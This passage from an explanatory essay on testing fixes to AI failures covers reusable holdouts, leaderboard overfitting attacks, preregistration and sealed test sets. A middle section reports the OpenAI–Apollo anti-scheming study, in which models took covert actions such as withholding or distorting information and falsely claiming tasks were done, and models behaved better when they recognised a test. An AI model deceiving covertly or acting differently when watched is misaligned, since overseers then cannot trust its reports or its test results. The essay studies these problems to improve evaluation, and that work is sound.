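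They also derived tighter guarantees, including one for the Gaussian mechanism. This method is simpler than Thresholdout because it adds normally distributed noise to every answer without comparing it with training data. For a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence, their formula implies that adding noise requires less data than splitting only when there are more than about 70 queries. At 70 queries, the holdout needs about 28,000 items. At 1,000 queries, adding noise requires about 100,000 items and splitting requires about 530,000.

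Actual errors can be much smaller than these worst-case margins. Rogers and colleagues simulated an analyst who asked mostly random queries, with occasional harder ones that combined the earlier answers to find a chance pattern. With more than 5,000 items, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 queries without an error above 10 points. However, the researchers could measure these errors only because they had created the population themselves.

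Their own method, Guess and Check, gives the developer a margin of error that doesn't rely on the worst case. The program uses one part of the data to guess the answer and its margin, then checks the guess against a second part. If the two agree closely enough, it releases the guess. Otherwise, it releases a rounded answer from the second part and applies a stricter check to later guesses. In one test with 30,000 items and 40,000 queries, only four guesses failed. With about 2,000 items, the method began to do better than splitting the data.

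### A benchmark of 400 prompts

Most benchmarks built after a failure are far smaller than that. Suppose a developer has a holdout of 400 safety prompts that the engineers have never read. The table below gives the margin within which all the answers should lie, with 95% confidence. The noise, given as a standard deviation, is chosen to make the Gaussian mechanism's guaranteed margin as small as possible.

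| Adaptive queries | Noise in each answer | Margin with noise | Margin with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | ±35 points | ±7 points |
| 4 | 9 points | ±45 points | ±16 points |
| 20 | 13 points | ±63 points | ±41 points |

A developer who can accept a margin of 16 points can get four useful answers by splitting the prompts into groups of 100. Adding noise instead makes even one answer too uncertain to use. The figures for splitting are cautious because they allow for any failure rate. If the true rate is about 20%, the margins for the four groups are about 10 points.

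Thresholdout's own proof doesn't help here either, because no noise setting satisfies both of its conditions. Keeping its answers within 10 points requires a noise scale of about 0.024 points, a tenth of the effect of a single prompt. Hiding individual prompts in a set of 400 requires a scale of at least 40 points.

Adding a moderate amount of noise without a guarantee would give the developer little protection. On 400 yes/no prompts, eight random submissions followed by the leaderboard attack's majority vote would raise a guessing score by about 4.5 points. Noise as large as the sampling noise, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, would reduce that gain to 3.2 points, but the attacker could restore it to 4.5 by making 16 random submissions.

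### Answering only yes or no

For a set this small, it is more useful to report only whether a fix passed, without a score. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes this method. The engineers propose a fix and a pass mark, and the program returns yes or no.

As long as every answer is no, the engineers learn nothing that affects the statistics. They could have pretended from the start that each fix had failed and gone on to the next, and they would have produced the same series of fixes up to the first yes. The fixes are therefore no more dependent on the holdout than a list written in advance, and the usual correction for testing a fixed list applies. More generally, if the engineers make at most $s$ attempts and stop after $k$ passes, and a bad fix passes any one test with probability at most $p$, the chance that they ever accept a bad fix is at most

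$$s^k p.$$

Suppose the developer wants evidence that a fix has brought the true failure rate below 10%, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong over the whole project. The engineers will stop at the first pass, so $k = 1$. The table shows the pass mark on 400 prompts and how often a fix with a true failure rate of 5% would pass.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of error per attempt | Most failures allowed | Chance that a good fix passes |
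|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 29 | 98% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 23 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 18 | 38% |

Twenty attempts are practical, and even a thousand leave a good fix some chance. Thresholdout would suit a long search less well, because each fix that overfits the training data uses up some of its budget, and most fixes tried in a long search may overfit. The Generic Holdout can reject many bad fixes as long as it accepts few.

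The drawback is that the engineers don't learn how close a failed fix came to passing, or the failure rate of a successful one. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small set to measure a result after it passes. The limit also depends on when the engineers stop. If they continue after the first pass and stop at the second, the limit for 20 attempts drops from 23 failures to 19.

### The Ladder

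A public leaderboard has to show scores, so yes-or-no answers aren't enough. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this purpose. It compares each new submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is better by more than a set step, the Ladder releases it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old best again.

This limits how much contestants can learn. With a step of 5 points, a score can improve only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions there are. The error bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions $k$, on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, whereas exact scores allow an error on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 20 submissions on 400 prompts, however, the bound is still more than 40 points.

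Blum and Hardt also give a practical version that automatically sets the step to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one so far. If the two differ on 10% of the 400 prompts, the step is 1.6 points, so the new version must get at least seven more prompts right than the best one to count as an improvement. Blum and Hardt call this a rule of thumb because repeated testing on the same data invalidates the usual significance level. It worked well in their trials. Under the leaderboard attack, the Ladder's scores stayed about as accurate as the best of many random guesses would be. When they applied it to the 1,785 real submissions in the photograph competition, the ranking hardly changed.

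### Several scores at once

The Ladder works because it reveals a new score only when a submission beats the previous best, but a safety benchmark often has more than one score. PatchBench, for example, counts both the harmful prompts that a model refuses and the harmless ones that it answers. A fix that sets no record on either count might still have the best overall result when the two are weighted equally.

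*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that for a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does for a single score. But if users may weight the criteria as they like, and the number of criteria grows with that logarithm, the test size needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions, which removes the advantage of reporting only records.

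They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. The attacker submitted random routers, programs that send each question to one of two existing models, and then combined the routers by majority vote. The researchers tried two rules for releasing scores. Under the first, the attacker saw the overall score only when it set a new record. Under the second, the attacker saw a router's separate task scores only if no earlier router had matched or beaten it on every task.

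| Average over the four benchmarks | Overall records only | Separate task scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and held-out scores (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Trials in which the attacker came first on the reused test but not on the held-out one | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than an ordinary team would make by hand. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development runs into the problem. The problem may matter more when AI agents run the search.

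A brief search of research papers found no language-model benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that uses Thresholdout. The search could easily have missed one, and companies don't publish all their internal methods. The sample sizes above are one plausible reason it is rare. Another is that engineers usually want to read a model's wrong answers, which they can't do with a reusable holdout.

### Errors that a reusable holdout leaves in place

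All these methods keep results on a holdout accurate for the population it was drawn from. If that is the wrong population, the results still don't measure how general the fix is.

On a second run, the unchanged model would fail about 36% of the 105 prompts it had failed once. If a developer split those prompts at random into a training set and a holdout, then applied a useless fix, both halves would show a failure rate of roughly 36%. Thresholdout would detect no overfitting and report the training figure, leaving the 100% baseline from the selection run uncorrected.

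Narrow coverage goes unnoticed in the same way, because a training set and a holdout that both contain only refund questions will give similar results.

A reusable holdout can help with some forking analysis choices. If the engineers want to try a second grader or a different threshold for severity, they can send each version as a separate query, and the guarantee covers them all. The holdout can't show which measure matters to customers.

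The theorem requires the holdout to be a random sample of the target population, but the training set can be any data. The travel company could therefore expose its benchmark's bias by using the 100 refund questions as the training set and a random sample of all conversations about its rules as the holdout. In the original example, the fixed assistant got 5% wrong on the benchmark and 14% in the population. With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout would usually detect the gap and report something near 14%. It would also use up some of its budget on nearly every query, because the two sets would keep giving different results, so the company would soon need a new holdout.

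## Test sets and analysis plans fixed before the fix

A developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing the test cases and scoring method before anyone starts work on the fix. Medical researchers do something similar when they preregister a trial. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes how researchers post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public site that records the date. They then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures.

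### Heart trials before and after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had funded to test drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure of whether a treatment works. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing the results.

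Registration could explain the fall because it requires investigators to name the primary outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators could have chosen their main result afterwards, almost half of these trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier share.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the fall. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but that should have favoured positive results. A shortage of good new drugs is also an unlikely cause, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied. However, better routine care may have made it harder for any added treatment to show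 a benefit, and the NHLBI took a more direct part in the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out the effect of better care, and they do not claim that registration caused the fall.

In their list of trials, the fall in the success rate remains even without the trials that used indirect measures, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. These measures are often easier to improve than survival, and they accounted for 10 of the 17 early successes. Among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, roughly 7 of 14 early trials and 1 of 21 later ones found a benefit. The list also weakens the case for registration, because 12 of the later trials had begun before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry, so their investigators can't have registered an outcome there at the start.

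Broader comparisons have found smaller differences. Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings*, found little evidence that registered and unregistered trials differed in how often they reported positive findings. van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without a registered plan. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116.

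van den Akker and colleagues also cite a comparison in which the share of positive results was 44% for registered reports and 96% for ordinary papers. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the result. This removes the journal's preference for positive results as well as the researchers' freedom to change the analysis, so the comparison can't show how much the plan alone contributed.

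Besides writing a plan, an AI developer has to keep its engineers away from the test questions. When investigators register a trial at the start, the patients' results do not exist yet, whereas the travel company's engineers could run its test questions in a few minutes.

### Separate test environments in the anti-scheming study

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, built separate training and test environments for a study of scheming. A scheming model pretends to share people's goals while secretly pursuing others. The teams measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025).

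They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles and reason about it before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. To test whether the training worked in unfamiliar situations, they used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers built the environments independently, with different methods and for different uses.

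| Test | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

The last row comes from an OpenAI test that uses conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, including requests that might lead a model to claim it had finished a task when it hadn't. OpenAI warns that the reductions are not directly comparable because the scoring differs, and says it doesn't fully understand why this reduction was smaller. Rare but serious failures also remained in the main tests, where a rate of 0.4% means one run in 250.

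The study kept the training and test environments separate by design. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the teams chose their definition of a covert action, the grader and the 26 evaluations before they saw any scores from the trained models, or how many versions of the training they tried. The teams don't seem to have hidden the test set from the people who worked on training, since they shared both the training and test datasets, and Apollo built training environments as well as leading the evaluations. Lucky choices are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold reduction in both models, but they could have made it look somewhat larger than it was.

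### When a model recognises the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini more often reasoned about being tested after the anti-scheming training. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such thoughts from a model's written reasoning, and less common when they inserted them. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from the models recognizing the test.

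Suppose, as an invented example, that o3 acts covertly only in runs where it doesn't suspect a test, and that these made up 80% of runs before training. Its overall rate of 13% then means a rate of about 16% in those runs. If training cuts their share to 40%, the new overall rate of 0.4% means a rate of 1% in those runs. The reduction that matters for real use is then 94%, slightly less than the measured 97%. For test recognition to explain the whole improvement, the share of runs where o3 doesn't suspect a test would have to fall from 80% to about 2.5%.

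Researchers can't measure that share directly, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, counts how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested, and also asks the model to tell test transcripts from real ones. The study adds that some recognition may be unavoidable. Many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use, so a well-informed model has reason to suspect a test.

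Test results can be impossible to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested. Sealing the test set keeps developers from tuning against the cases, but it would not have solved this problem, because a model can recognise an artificial scenario it has never seen. Developers can decide in advance to report how often the model mentions being tested and to include cases from ordinary use.

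### A procedure for a newly noticed failure

The travel company could follow these steps after the first customer complained about a refund that the assistant had wrongly promised:

1. Write a rule for sampling cases, such as every tenth conversation in July in which a customer asked about a refund. Keep every case that fits the rule, whether or not the assistant answered it correctly.
2. Group the cases by cause or source, and seal some of the groups. All the rewordings of one complaint go into the same group. Give the engineers the other groups to work on.
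3. Ask people outside the fixing team to write further cases from a short description of the failure. They should not see the fix or the engineers' examples, and their cases join the sealed set.
4. Write down the metric, the grader, the threshold for success and the number of cases. Record the date and give someone outside the team a copy.
5. Finish the fix. Then open the sealed set once, and run both the old and new versions on it.
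6. Report every planned result, including those that got worse, along with any departure from the plan.

If the company split individual cases at random, one customer's complaint could appear in the engineers' set in English and in the sealed set in Spanish, so the engineers would already have seen part of the test. Sealing whole groups prevents this and also tests whether the fix works on causes or sources that the engineers did not study.

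Step 4 removes the choices that would otherwise depend on the results. The company would decide beforehand whether "you may be eligible for a refund" counts as a false promise, and would name a second measure for customers the assistant wrongly refuses. It should also check the grader before finalising the plan. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how neural networks represent data, tested its measurement code on artificial data with known answers before analysing any real data. The code passed four of six checks, and the paper reports the two failures.

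*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a check that suits noisy answers: comparing two samples of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If the travel company's grader found a clear improvement between two runs of the unfixed assistant, the company would know its method was flawed before it had a result to defend.

Running the old version in step 5 gives a fresh baseline, and a retrained control would show how many failures disappear after unrelated training. If the fix fails, the engineers will want to read the wrong answers and try again. The opened set then becomes a validation set, so a developer who expects several attempts should seal several sets at the start.

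### How many cases to seal

The plan should include enough cases to detect the improvement that the developer cares about. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the failure rates before and after the fix, and the two versions' results are independent, the number of cases needed for each version is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}.$$

This is Miller's sample-size formula applied to pass-or-fail scores. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the power) at 80%. For a drop from 10% to 5%, the formula gives $7.85 \times 0.1375 / 0.0025$, or about 430.

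| Failure rate before and after | Cases for each version |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 20% and 14% | about 610 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |

The second row is the booking assistant's true improvement over all conversations about the company's rules. With 100 cases for each version, the company could reliably detect a fall from 10% only if the fix brought the rate down to about 1%.

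Running both versions on the same cases usually reduces the number of cases needed, because the two versions tend to fail on the same ones. If a fix corrects 5% of the cases and breaks none, about 150 cases are enough. If it corrects 7% and breaks 2%, the failure rate falls by the same 5 points, but the developer needs about 275 cases.

These figures assume independent cases. If a developer wrote ten versions of each of 43 complaints, and all ten versions of a complaint always passed or failed together, the 430 prompts would provide no more information than 43. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore treats each question and all its paraphrases as one unit when it calculates the margin of error. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation methods for language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

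A test with no failures also leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this result to medical reviewers as the rule of three. Zero failures in 300 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. If the grader catches only two thirds of failures, the limit rises to 1.5%. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 conversations, a developer with a perfect grader would need about 30,000 cases with no failures.

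### Failures that nobody foresaw

The procedure begins after someone has noticed a failure, so it doesn't require anyone to write tests for failures they haven't thought of. The travel company can wait for the refund complaint, but it must then write its sampling rule and seal some cases before the engineers start rewording the assistant's instructions.

Developers can also collect cases before they know what they will look for. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to preview how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations from an earlier model's real use, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each and have the new model write the next response. They argue that most pre-release tests cover too little, don't represent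 real use and are easy to recognise as tests.

A developer who keeps a random sample of such conversations can return to it when a new failure appears. The developer will need a new grader, but nobody will have chosen the conversations because a model failed on them. People outside the company can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI found that 95% of the failure rates it predicted from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in its own products. Such predictions are too imprecise to tell 10% from 5%, but they can separate common failures from rare ones because the rates ranged over a factor of 10,000.

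A random sample may contain no examples of a very rare failure, so the developer still depends on people to write cases that provoke it.

### Sets that age or leak

A sealed test set can go out of date. Airline rules change, so some of the travel company's correct answers become wrong, and customers start asking about things that nobody mentioned in July. The company can then apply its written sampling rule again to a later month. It should also run the old version of the assistant on the new cases, in case they are harder.

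Cases can also leak. An engineer might find them in a shared folder, or a later model might train on logs that contain them. The company can reduce the risk by having someone outside the fixing team control access and by logging every run. To check for a leak, it could ask its outside writers for fresh cases under the original instructions. If the assistant does worse on the fresh cases, the old ones may have leaked or the new ones may be harder. Testing an older model that never had access to either set can help show which.

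The test set only needs to stay sealed until the company has judged the fix. After that, the company can still use it as a regression test and seal new cases for the next fix.

### Departures from the plan

Researchers often depart from registered plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. All but two departed from their plans, and the authors fully disclosed the departures in only one. In medicine, *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a review of 27 studies that compared trials' registered and published primary outcomes. In the median study, the two differed in 31% of trials.

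Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared published trials in five leading medical journals with the outcomes their investigators had specified. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the project covered 67 trials. It found that the published papers omitted 354 planned outcomes and added 357 others without identifying them as unplanned. Such widespread switching may be one reason registered studies often have as many positive results as unregistered ones.

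Machine-learning researchers may find a plan just as hard to follow. In interviews for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), one participant worried that preregistration would limit creativity, and their comments suggested they would have gone back to the test data if the analysis had continued. Another proposed writing down unexpected patterns in the validation data before opening the test data. This leaves room for discovery, because a pattern that reappears in previously unseen data is much less likely to be chance.

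Departing from a plan can be the right decision. If the travel company finds after opening its sealed set that the grader misread every answer in Spanish, it should correct the grades for both versions of the assistant and publish the original result too. When van den Akker and colleagues realised that their planned comparison treated the two groups of studies differently, they changed it, explained why, and reported both analyses, which led to the same conclusion.

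The dates of changes also matter. *From Plato to Aristotle* logs when each plan was frozen and lists the amendments. One amendment changed the pass criterion for a pilot run before the run was evaluated, so the outcome could not have influenced the new criterion.

### Sealed sets made only from the noticed failure

A sealed set stops engineers from tuning a fix to its cases, but the cases may still represent only a small part of the target population. Suppose refund questions make up a fifth of the booking assistant's conversations about the company's rules. The old assistant gets 40% of them wrong and the new one 10%, while both get 15% wrong on every other subject. The failure rate over all conversations then falls from 20% to 14%, as in the original example.

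| Cases used to judge the fix | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 questions that the engineers tuned on | 50% | 5% |
| A sealed random sample of refund questions | 40% | 10% |
| A sealed random sample of all rule conversations | 20% | 14% |

Using sealed refund questions reduces the apparent gain from 45 points to 30. The 30-point gain is accurate for refunds, but it is still five times the true gain of 6 points over all conversations.

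Hidden benchmarks and Petri audits helped with this problem in the automated searches because they used other datasets and scenarios. The travel company can widen its own test by describing the failure more broadly to the outside writers. Writers who are told that "the assistant promises refunds that the rules don't allow" will write more refund questions, while writers who are told that "the assistant invents a rule when its instructions don't cover the question" will also ask about baggage, name changes and missed connections. To claim an improvement across all of these subjects, the company also needs the random sample of conversations, since only that sample shows how often each subject comes up.
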